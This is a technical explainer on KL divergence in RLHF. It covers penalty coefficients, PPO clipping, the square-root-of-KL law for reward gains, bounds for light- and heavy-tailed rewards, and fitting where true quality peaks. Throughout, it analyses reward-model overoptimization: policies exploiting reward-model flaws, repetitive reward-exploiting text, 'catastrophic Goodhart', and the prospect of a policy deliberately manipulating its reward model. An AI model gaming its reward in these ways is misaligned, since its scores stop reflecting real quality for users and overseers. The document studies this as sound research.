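According to the RLHF Book lecture, the widely used TRL library has since deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and practitioners have gone back to a small fixed β or none. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) still used adaptive control. It searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that finished above 20 nats, because larger KL values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Discarding those runs makes sense when the goal is a usable model, but a study of overoptimization needs them because they cover the part of the curve under investigation.

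### Raising n, and varying β in DPO

For best-of-n, inverting the formula derived earlier gives n of about e^(KL+1), so each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Gao and colleagues avoided drawing a fresh set of responses for each n by using an estimator that gives the results for every intermediate n from one large set. It weights each response by the chance that it would be the best of a random subset of size n. The smallest KL above zero is 0.19 nats, at n = 2.

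DPO's β plays the same role as the penalty coefficient, because DPO's derivation starts from the tilted optimum. A smaller β generally gives a larger KL. More epochs can also increase the KL, because the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens. If a model can rank every training pair correctly, the loss can always fall further, and more training can keep pushing the policy away from π₀. DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so its logs don't include KL(π‖π₀). Estimating it requires sampling responses from each finished model and computing their log probabilities under both π and π₀.

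Training a separate model for every β takes a lot of compute. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids this by using the tilting formula, which implies that the optimum for β/λ is proportional to π₀·(π_β/π₀)^λ, where π_β is the optimum for β. Mixing the two models' logits (their raw scores before conversion to probabilities) at each token approximates this optimum, with weight λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the initial one. The paper used the estimate to choose β for each training example. The same mixture could supply a range of doses from a single trained model, with λ below 1 giving smaller doses. The mixture is a new policy, so its KL has to be measured separately.

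### PPO's limit on each update

PPO's limit on each update is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. The limit applies to the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, PPO removes the incentive to move it further out. The updated policy then generates the next batch and becomes the new reference for the ratio. Ten updates within the band, each raising a token's probability by 20%, therefore raise it more than sixfold.

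Gao and colleagues note that this limit, known as clipping, indirectly makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly, provided that the PPO implementation is well tuned. They could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty and the clip conflict. The penalty keeps the policy near π₀, while the clip keeps each update near the current policy. As the current policy moves away from π₀, fewer policies satisfy both. They propose penalizing the KL from both π₀ and the current policy, which is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two. For a series of models trained to different KL values, the KL to report is still the one from π₀.

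### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

The KL penalty is still standard with reward models, but practice is divided on verifiable tasks, such as maths problems, where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source reinforcement learning system, dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. The technical report on the language model GLM-5 (2026) describes dropping it "to accelerate RL improvement". The Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have neither a penalty nor a reference policy, according to the RLHF Book lecture.

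For long tasks with many tool calls, researchers have shifted their attention to a different gap, the one between the policy being updated and the copy that generates the text. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work in a computer terminal and masked the tokens on which these two policies disagreed too much. The lecture's author, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

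Other teams needed the penalty:

- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without it and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the cause may be specific to visual-spatial problems.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026), on translating questions into database queries, used β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then zero. A run with no penalty lost most of its variety early and stopped improving, while the run with the schedule went on improving.
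- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty. There a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse without preventing it.

These coefficients are very small compared with the rewards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for verifiable tasks and treats 1 as a stress test. The tilting formula shows why a coefficient of 0.04 barely limits the success rate. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and the initial model is right one time in ten. The optimal policy is then right 23% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.25 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. Its KL from the initial model can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, because tilting leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged. Lowering β below about 0.1 therefore adds almost nothing to the optimal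 policy's KL.

Setting β to exactly zero removes that protection. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then does not depend on the base model, so all policies that always answer correctly are equally good, however far they have moved. The KL from π₀ can still be measured for such a run.

Some long runs keep the KL penalty but update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and stall training, so it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes its reference at regular intervals. The logged KL restarts from zero at each reset. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 with a reset between them would end at the policy for β = 0.5, because the tilts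 multiply. The logged KL would be 0.25 nats for the first round and 0.28 for the second, while the KL from π₀ would be 1.11.

The form of the penalty also matters. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of different versions. They recommend either subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as PPO does, or adding half its square to the loss. The two give the same gradient when the responses come from the current policy. Half the squared log-ratio is a sound penalty even when the KL is large, although it measures a large KL poorly. Using the plain log-ratio as a loss has no effect on average.

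GRPO, which is common on verifiable tasks, scores each response against others to the same prompt. Its KL penalty is (r − 1) − log r, where r = π₀/π. Liu and colleagues show that the gradient of this penalty only approximates the correct one. When a response has become 1,000 times likelier than under π₀, the penalty should push its probability down with a strength proportional to log 1,000, or 6.9, but GRPO's strength is 0.999. When a response has become 1,000 times less likely, GRPO pushes its probability up with a strength of 999 instead of 6.9. The same β can therefore lead to different KLs under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO's penalty is weakest on the responses that contribute most to KL(π‖π₀).

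### Faults in a dose series

If a controller starts with β too low, the KL may overshoot its target before β rises enough to bring it back down. A checkpoint at 8 nats on the way up can then differ in reward and behaviour from one at 8 nats on the way down. If the plotting code sorts points by KL, it joins them into a jagged line that looks like noise. Plotting KL against training steps first reveals the overshoot, and connecting the points in training order keeps it visible in later plots.

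A script that ends the run the first time the logged KL passes a limit can stop too soon, because the logged value is noisy. Suppose the limit is 10 nats, the true KL is 9, and the error in each batch has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single batch has only a 2% chance of reading above 10, but over 50 such batches the chance of at least one false alarm is about 68%. Averaging over several batches helps, and training past the limit and choosing the checkpoint afterwards is safer still. Instability can also cut runs short. Bai and colleagues stopped some unstable runs early and found smaller models generally harder to stabilize, so comparisons between model sizes may have fewer small models at high KL.

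Evenly spaced checkpoints can leave too few models near zero KL. If KL grows quadratically and reaches 100 nats after 1,000 steps, checkpoints every 100 steps fall at 1, 4, 9 nats and so on, with none between 0 and 1. On a square-root axis, that gap is as wide as the range from 1 to 4 nats. Checkpoints at about steps 10, 30 and 50 would fill it, at 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25 nats. Fitted formulas are also least reliable at the start of the curve. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, and they doubted that it held there. Estimates of such small KLs are noisy relative to their size, so these checkpoints need more sampled responses than later ones.

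## Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, across a series of policies, proxy reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of KL, or d. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the KL.

They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, all seven trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Reward rose roughly linearly with d for much of training. When all the policies had the same reward models for training and scoring, the lines of reward against d were also roughly parallel, so small and large policies gained about the same reward at a given d, whatever their initial reward.

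The smaller models' curves were less stable. Bai and colleagues thought the likely cause was that 52-billion-parameter models had written the responses in the comparison data, so a small model's text was unlike the text the reward models had learned to score. The lines were clearest with the largest reward models. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually got low scores from the largest one.

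### Small changes of policy

Bai and colleagues explained the linear relation between reward and √KL by considering a policy that has moved only slightly from π₀. KL is smooth and has its minimum, zero, at π₀, so it grows with the square of the policy's change. Nobody had optimized π₀ for reward, so reward has no minimum or maximum there and changes in direct proportion to the policy's change. The change in reward is therefore proportional to √KL.

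To find the slope, write the trained policy as

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · [1 + ε·g(x, y)],

where ε is the size of the change and g is its direction, positive for responses that training makes more likely. The average of g under π₀ has to be zero, or the new probabilities would not add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL, with log(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2, gives

KL ≈ ε² · Var(g) / 2.

The gain in average reward is ε · Cov(g, r), with both the variance and the covariance taken under π₀. Eliminating ε leaves

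gain ≈ ρ · σ · √(2·KL).

Here σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the initial policy, and ρ is the correlation between g and the reward. The slope depends on how much the rewards varied before training and on how closely the changes from training followed the reward. For example, if training also teaches the model to use British spelling, and spelling doesn't affect the reward, the KL rises without increasing the reward, so ρ falls.

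Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF training stays within this range of small changes. That is hard to accept literally for whole responses, because the approximation needs ε·g to be well below 1, meaning that no common response changes its probability by a large fraction. This condition fails before the KL reaches 1 nat, and their runs went to tens of nats.

### Exponential tilting

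The line can stay straight at a large KL if the rewards have the right distribution. Take the optimal policy from the last section, π₀ · exp(r/β) rescaled, and write t for 1/β. Let ψ(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(t·r) under π₀. Its first derivative ψ′(t) is the average reward under the tilted policy, its second derivative is the variance of the reward under that policy, and

KL = t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t).

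For small t, ψ(t) is approximately μt + σ²t²/2, where μ is the average reward under π₀. Then

gain ≈ t·σ², KL ≈ t²σ²/2, and so gain ≈ σ·√(2·KL).

This is the small-change result with ρ = 1, since tilting changes each response's probability in proportion to its reward. If rewards are Gaussian under π₀, ψ is exactly quadratic and the result holds at any KL. Tilting then shifts the whole distribution up by t·σ² without changing its width. For any reward distribution, reward at the optimum rises by β points per extra nat of KL, so each extra nat adds less reward as β falls.

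In a simplified model of a long response, a large KL can come from small changes to each token. Suppose that each of T tokens contributes to the reward independently, with standard deviation s, and that training shifts each token's distribution by k nats. If k is small, a token gains s·√(2k), and the response gains T·s·√(2k). The response's σ is s·√T and its KL is T·k, so the gain is again σ·√(2·KL). Fifty nats over 250 tokens is only 0.2 nats per token. Real reward models don't add up separate scores for tokens, so this only illustrates how Bai and colleagues could have seen a straight line at KLs where their argument, applied to whole responses, no longer works.

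Rewards that are not Gaussian bend the line. Keeping one more term in ψ gives

gain / (σ·√(2·KL)) ≈ 1 + skewness · √(2·KL) / 6.

Skewness is positive when a distribution has a long upper tail and negative when it has a long lower one. A long upper tail bends the curve upwards, because there are rare, very good responses for training to promote. The earlier prompt with three possible responses has a skewness of 1.4 and a σ of 0.57:

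| β | KL in nats | Gain in reward | σ·√(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Near 0 | 3.00 | 1.65 | 1.40 |

The gain is above σ·√(2·KL) in every row. Any claim that this expression is a ceiling therefore needs a condition on the rewards.

### The upper limit

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that it is a ceiling when rewards are Gaussian. They used the entropy inequality, which holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function f:

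average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log( average of exp(f) under Q ).

The inequality follows from the last section's derivation of the optimal policy, with f in place of r/β and Q in place of π₀. The average of f minus the KL is at most log Z, the last term on the right.

Now let P be the trained policy, Q the initial one and K the KL between them, and choose f = t·(r − μ) for some positive t. For Gaussian rewards the average of exp(f) under the initial policy is exp(t²σ²/2), so

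t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2.

This is true for every t, so it is true for the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ. Substituting that value gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2K).

The proof does not depend on how the policy was trained, so the same limit applies to PPO, DPO and best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues study a setting where responses have independent Gaussian gold rewards and the policy learns about them only through pairwise comparisons, so the number of comparisons sets a second limit. They show that when both the KL and the number of comparisons are large, the optimized policy comes close to σ·√(2K) for some sets of comparisons and some base policies.

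The proof doesn't require Gaussian rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states the limit for sub-Gaussian rewards, for which the average of exp(t·(r − μ)) under π₀ is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. The σ in the limit is the smallest number that satisfies this condition, and it can be larger than the standard deviation. For the three-response prompt, it is about 0.70, while the standard deviation is 0.57. With σ = 0.70, the limit at β = 0.5 is 1.04, just above the actual gain of 1.03.

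A simpler proof exists for rewards that can't exceed a fixed size, but Mroueh points out that this is unrealistic because a reward model usually ends in a layer that can output any number. He also concludes that raising the limit requires a starting model whose rewards have a longer tail, not a better algorithm. With somewhat longer tails, which statisticians call sub-gamma, the limit becomes σ·√(2K) + c·K, where c describes the tail. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, tilting to 10 nats gains 12.6 points, compared with 4.5 for Gaussian rewards with the same standard deviation.

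The limit on the gain depends on the direction of KL. Mroueh applies the same argument with the policies swapped and shows that the gain is also at most σ·√(2·KL(π₀‖π)), where σ now describes the rewards under the trained policy. Suppose the behaviour in the earlier example, which rises from one in a million responses to half, earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. The true gain is then 0.5 points. KL(π‖π₀) is 6.21 nats and gives a limit of 0.67 points, while KL(π₀‖π) is 0.69 nats and gives a limit of 0.59.

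### Best-of-n against the limit

Best-of-n is a convenient test because, when rewards are Gaussian, its gain is the expected maximum of n draws, which statisticians have tabulated. The best-of-n formula gives the KL.

| n | KL in nats | Limit | Actual gain | Gain divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ | 0.92 |
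| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.47σ | 4.27σ | 0.96 |

Best-of-n is therefore within a tenth of the best possible result at every n, without any training. Bai and colleagues noted that their curve had nearly the same shape as one in the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, which plotted the average reward of the top k of N samples against log(N/k). They suggested that reinforcement learning might change a policy much as rejecting poor samples does. Keeping a top fraction is a little less efficient than best-of-n. With Gaussian rewards, keeping the best tenth gives a KL of 2.3 nats and raises the average reward by 1.75σ, which is 82% of the limit.

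### How much of the KL bought reward

Dividing a policy's gain by σ·√(2K) shows how efficiently it turned KL into reward:

gain-to-bound ratio = (average reward under π − average reward under π₀) / (σ·√(2K)).

For small changes this is the correlation ρ from the earlier formula.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that σ is 1 point and a training run ends 20 nats from its starting point with a gain of 3 points. The limit at 20 nats is 6.3 points, so the ratio is 0.47. Its square, 0.225, is the share of the KL that the gain required: a tilted policy would have earned the same 3 points with 4.5 nats. The other 15.5 nats also have an exact meaning. If π* is the tilted policy with the same average reward as π, then

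KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π‖π*),

so the surplus is the KL between the trained policy and the most economical policy that scores as well.

Gao and colleagues point out that extra KL can come from changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward and raise neither the proxy nor the gold score. For example, if training makes every answer open with a phrase that the initial model used once in a thousand answers, that phrase alone adds 6.9 nats. They also note that very small but well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a lot, so a low KL doesn't guarantee that little has changed.

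The ratio is easy to get wrong in the choice of σ. It should measure how much rewards vary between responses to the same prompt. Some prompts have higher average scores than others, but training can't change which prompts people send. Pooling all responses and taking one standard deviation would count that variation, make σ too large and make the ratio look too low. Combining prompts also needs some care:

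- **Averaging.** A policy tilted with a single β gains σ·√(2K) where σ² is the average of the variances on each prompt. If σ is 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another, the combined σ is 1.12.
- **Best-of-n.** It spends the same KL on every prompt, including those where the responses are all about equally good. Its gain therefore follows the plain average of the two, 1.0, and it loses about another tenth.

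The ratio can exceed 1 when rewards are skewed, as in the three-response example. A safer denominator is the gain of the tilted policy itself, which one can estimate with the reweighting method that Ziegler and colleagues used. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and calculated the KL directly from the weights. A sample of that size can't show the frontier beyond 9.0 nats, because the KL is largest when all the weight is on one response, where it equals log 8,192.

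The ratio also doesn't measure quality. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model and changes little else will have a high ratio for the proxy reward.

### Bends in measured curves

Gao and colleagues also found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly linearly with d, for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, but they did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy curves. The curves bent at low KL, and a few runs with very small reward models or datasets were outliers. The best-of-n curves looked straight but were slightly concave, so a straight line fitted them poorly. When they fitted the formulas for gold reward to the proxy scores instead, the formulas underestimated the proxy reward at higher KLs.

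Under the small-change formula, an early bend means that ρ changed during the run. Gao and colleagues don't give a cause. One possibility is that reward-irrelevant changes accumulate at a different rate early in training than later.

The concave best-of-n curves are more surprising. With Gaussian rewards, the ratio in the table above climbs from 0.91 to 0.96 as n rises, so the curve should bend very slightly upwards. The proxy rewards may have had a shorter upper tail than a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues saw a left skew, which bends the line down, when a public reward model scored responses from Llama 2, although theirs were different models. The error that Beirami and colleagues found in the best-of-n formula could also explain the concave shape, since it would flatten the curve by stretching its right side.

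Gao and colleagues give one example that fits the short-tail explanation, a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best proxy score among the model's answers rose from −0.19 with one sample to 0.90 with 100, but only to 0.95 with 30,000. Almost all of the gain came in the first 1.9 units of d, and very little in the next 1.2. This is a single set of samples for one prompt, and the average over many prompts is far smoother.

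Bends are easier to see if you plot each policy's gain divided by its d against d. A straight line through the origin becomes horizontal in this plot, so any slope is a departure from the rule. The points near zero need the extra samples recommended in the last section.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The proof of the upper limit requires the average of exp(t·(r − μ)) under π₀ to be finite for some positive t. This fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x, as it does for incomes or earthquake damage. Kwa and colleagues proved that there is then no upper limit. For any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards under π₀, some other distribution has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes.

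The construction makes rare, very high rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so a reward above 1,000 has a chance of one in a billion. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL of only 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a KL of 0.0003 nats. With Gaussian rewards and a σ of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a KL of 50 nats.

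This works because each response's contribution to KL is the logarithm of how much more likely it has become, multiplied by how often the policy now produces it. The higher a response's reward, the less often the policy needs to produce it to reach the same average reward. The logarithm grows too slowly to offset this, so the KL falls. Kwa and colleagues showed that the same holds for a language model that writes token by token and receives one reward at the end.

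The proxy reward is the true quality of a response plus the reward model's error, and the damage depends on which of the two has the heavy tail. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true quality is not, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their true quality is no better than the initial model's. This is possible because the upper limit still applies to true quality. If quality is Gaussian, a policy at 0.15 nats can improve it by at most 0.55 standard deviations, and one at 0.0003 nats by at most 0.02. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

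They proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy instead increases without limit as β goes to zero. They think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly Gaussian. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 2 also looked roughly Gaussian, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find text that the larger model rated highly. The 13.35-nat policy described earlier, which produces the best string from that search 1% of the time, scored only 0.026 points more than Llama 2. None of these results suggests a heavy tail, but they are evidence about the total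 score and only indirectly about the error.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that public reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so its main experiments had to use constructed heavy-tailed rewards. It includes an example in which the gain in reward grows without limit while the KL stays below 1 nat. The example draws n rewards, each with probability exp(−√x) of exceeding x, then picks the highest with probability 1/log n and otherwise picks one at random. With n = 1,000, the KL from a purely random pick is 0.59 nats and the average reward rises by 8.1 points. With n = 1,000,000, the KL is 0.74 nats and the gain is 15.0 points.

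Their remedy is the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. A response that has become a billion times more likely adds far more to this measure than to KL, so limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the reward, even for the heavy-tailed distributions they study. Best-of-n avoids the problem without such a limit, because it can't make a response more than n times as likely as it was under π₀. Best-of-1,000 would raise the chance of the one-in-a-billion reward above to one in a million at most.

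The theorems prove that the dangerous policies exist, but not how likely reinforcement learning is to find them. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result of training depends on its dynamics. A response with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not appear in a run of a few million episodes, so training would have to reach it through more common responses whose rewards rise along the way.

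### The conjectures of Bai and colleagues

Bai and colleagues followed their result with several guesses, which they presented as conjectures.

The guess that has held up best is that the line is an upper bound on reward at a given KL. When rewards are sub-Gaussian, the gain in reward provably can't exceed σ·√(2K), and the public reward models tested so far appear to have light enough tails for this limit to be relevant. But the line from a particular run usually lies below the limit and has a different slope. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward their policies reached at a given KL, so the line from their unpenalized runs can't have been an upper bound.

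One suggestion for extending the relation further is to replace √KL with a length in the Fisher geometry, which measures a path between two policies by adding up √(2·KL) over many tiny steps. The two measures agree over very short distances. But the shortest such path between any two distributions is never longer than π (3.14), and best-of-n nearly reaches that limit at n = 1,000, with a length of 3.02. Raising n to 60,000 increases the length only to 3.13, while the gain for Gaussian rewards rises from 3.24σ to 4.27σ, so a plot of gain against length would turn nearly vertical instead of staying straight. Paths limited to policies the network can represent may be longer, so a version of the idea could still work.

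Reinforcement learning might teach a model new skills or only make it favour things it could already do. Bai and colleagues proposed treating the region where reward is linear in √KL as a sign of the latter. This has little mathematical support, because departures from linearity come from the distribution of rewards.

Suppose the initial model solves a maths problem once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy then reaches a 10% success rate at a KL of 1.1 nats, 50% at 6.2 and nearly 100% at 13.8. Plotted against d, the success rate is almost flat at first and then rises sharply, even though the initial model could already solve the problem on rare occasions. Conversely, with Gaussian rewards the line is still straight at 50 nats, where a best-of-n search would need about 10²² samples. A behaviour that the initial model would not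 show in 10²² attempts is new in practice, though not formally, since a language model gives every possible response some probability.

A better test is to estimate how often the initial model produces the behaviour, by sampling from it or by adding up the log probabilities it gives to examples.

If the lines for different model sizes are parallel, a developer could predict how a large model would score at each d by training a small model, measuring its gain at that d, and adding the gain to the untrained large model's score. Bai and colleagues thought this pattern might also explain why RLHF has an effect similar to a large increase in model size.

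The slope of each line is ρσ√2, where σ is the spread of the scores that a model's own responses receive. The derivation doesn't require ρσ to be the same for every model size. A large model whose answers are all fairly good could have a smaller σ, and so a flatter line. Gao and colleagues saw something like this when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less gold reward, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, so it must have gained less proxy reward as well. This is weak evidence against parallel lines, because they compared only two sizes, while Bai and colleagues compared seven that differed by a factor of 4,000. But Bai and colleagues had the most trouble with their small models, which are the ones one would extrapolate from. They also warned, about a different result, that conclusions from small models could be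 wrong for large ones. In that case, RLHF lowered small models' scores on many standard tests but raised those of their two largest models on tests without worked examples.

A more cautious version of the method would measure σ directly on the large model, which takes only sampling and scoring, and carry over the gain-to-bound ratio from the small one. The forecast at K nats would then be the large model's starting score plus ratio · σ · √(2K). For example, if a small model's runs have a ratio of 0.5 and the large model's σ is 0.8 points, the predicted gain at 20 nats is 2.5 points. Before relying on this forecast, a developer can use two small models to check whether the ratio transfers any better than the slope.

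## Finding the KL at which true quality peaks

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained a series of policies with different KL penalty coefficients, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by Reddit users. As KL from the supervised model grew, labelers chose the policies' summaries more often at first, then less often. The reward model kept predicting improvement, and at the highest KL its scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

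One policy in the series had a KL of 250 nats. Its summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so the average token contributed more than 5 nats. A token with a log-ratio of 5 is about 150 times as likely under the trained model as under the supervised model. Text that unusual probably had little in common with the summaries the reward model had learned to score.

The peak depends on which score the policy optimizes. When the same team used best-of-n to maximize ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, human preference peaked sooner and at a lower level than with any of their reward models. They plotted human preference against KL using an earlier version of the reward model, so the final version's peak may be at a different KL.

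### Splitting the comparison data

Finding a peak this way takes new human judgments for every policy in the series. Bai and colleagues tried a test that reuses existing comparisons instead. They split their data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes against a reward model from the first half, and scored each policy with held-out reward models of seven sizes from the second half.

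The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The separation comes no later than the peak if the held-out model tracks true quality. At the peak, true quality is level while the proxy reward is still rising, so the gap between them must already be growing. But a gap does not prove that a peak is near. Gao and colleagues give a simple case in which the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, both Gaussian. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gain in quality is then

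proxy gain · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy point is real. The gap widens from the start, and quality never falls.

The test can also miss a real decline, because both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers. A bias towards long answers, for example, could raise both scores even as quality falls. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that such shared failures make the test inconclusive. They also had crowdworkers directly compare snapshots from training. The models improved substantially, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

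A policy can also be past the peak on some prompts and short of it on others. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy when a user expressed slight displeasure. They concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A single quality curve averaged over both kinds of prompt could have hidden the difference.

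### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues could measure complete curves for many reward models because they used a 6-billion-parameter gold model, rather than people, to judge the responses. Their standard policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered the varied instructions used for InstructGPT. In each pair of the policy's responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the 100,000 pairs and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. They also tried two proxy sizes below 3 million parameters, but left them out because they barely beat chance and did not fit the trends.

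They shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average was zero for every reward model, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. In both formulas, α scales a gain proportional to d, and β scales a loss that grows faster than d. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model would learn to favour length, and optimization would keep lengthening answers after extra length had stopped helping.

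Ordinary least squares is enough to fit either formula, because R is linear in α and β. For best-of-n, one regresses the gain in gold reward on d and d² with no constant term. For reinforcement learning, d·log d replaces d².

The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula because, as described earlier, the researchers used it to predict results from 6 to 10 nats in advance. This range corresponds to a d, the square root of the KL, of 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they already had the whole curve when they chose the formula. They fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part and checked the prediction against the rest, which is a weaker test because the high-KL results could have influenced the choice of formula.

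The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero because its slope, α − β − β·log d, contains a logarithm. The researchers tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope at zero finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power, d^γ, which required a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ, where a power behaves much like a logarithm, so they kept log d.

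Gao and colleagues list several limits on how far the results carry over:

- The gold model stands in for human labels, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people actually want.
- The proxy and gold models may resemble each other more than a reward model resembles a person.
- Nearly all the results come from one set of prompts, although the researchers saw visually similar curves in a web-browsing question-answering task.
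- The trends may break if policies become capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered theirs too weak for this.

### Locating the peaks

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, setting α − β − β·log d to zero gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d*.

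The KL at the peak is d* squared. Here are both calculations with made-up coefficients:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| α (made up) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| β (made up) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| d* | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 25 nats | 148 nats |

A KL of 6.25 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 samples. In one chart, Gao and colleagues give α/(2β) as the highest best-of-n gold score, but under their formula it is the value of d, the square root of the KL, at which the score peaks.

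The shape of each curve around its peak does not depend on the coefficients. If u is d divided by d*, the share of the peak gain is 1 − (u − 1)² for best-of-n and u·(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning:

| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
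| 4 | 0% | 61% |

The curves are flat near the peak, so missing it slightly loses almost no quality. Stopping at half the peak KL loses less than training to double it, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies is safer aiming low.

Flatness also makes the peak hard to locate from noisy scores. The problem is worse for the reinforcement learning formula, because its peak depends exponentially on α/β. If β in the example were 0.25 instead of 0.30, the peak KL would be 55 nats instead of 20. The same proportional change in β would move the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 9 nats. An estimate should therefore be reported with an interval, found by refitting the formula on many random resamples of the prompts and, if there are several runs, of the seeds. If the runs stop before the gold reward starts to fall, the interval for a reinforcement learning peak may be too wide to be useful.

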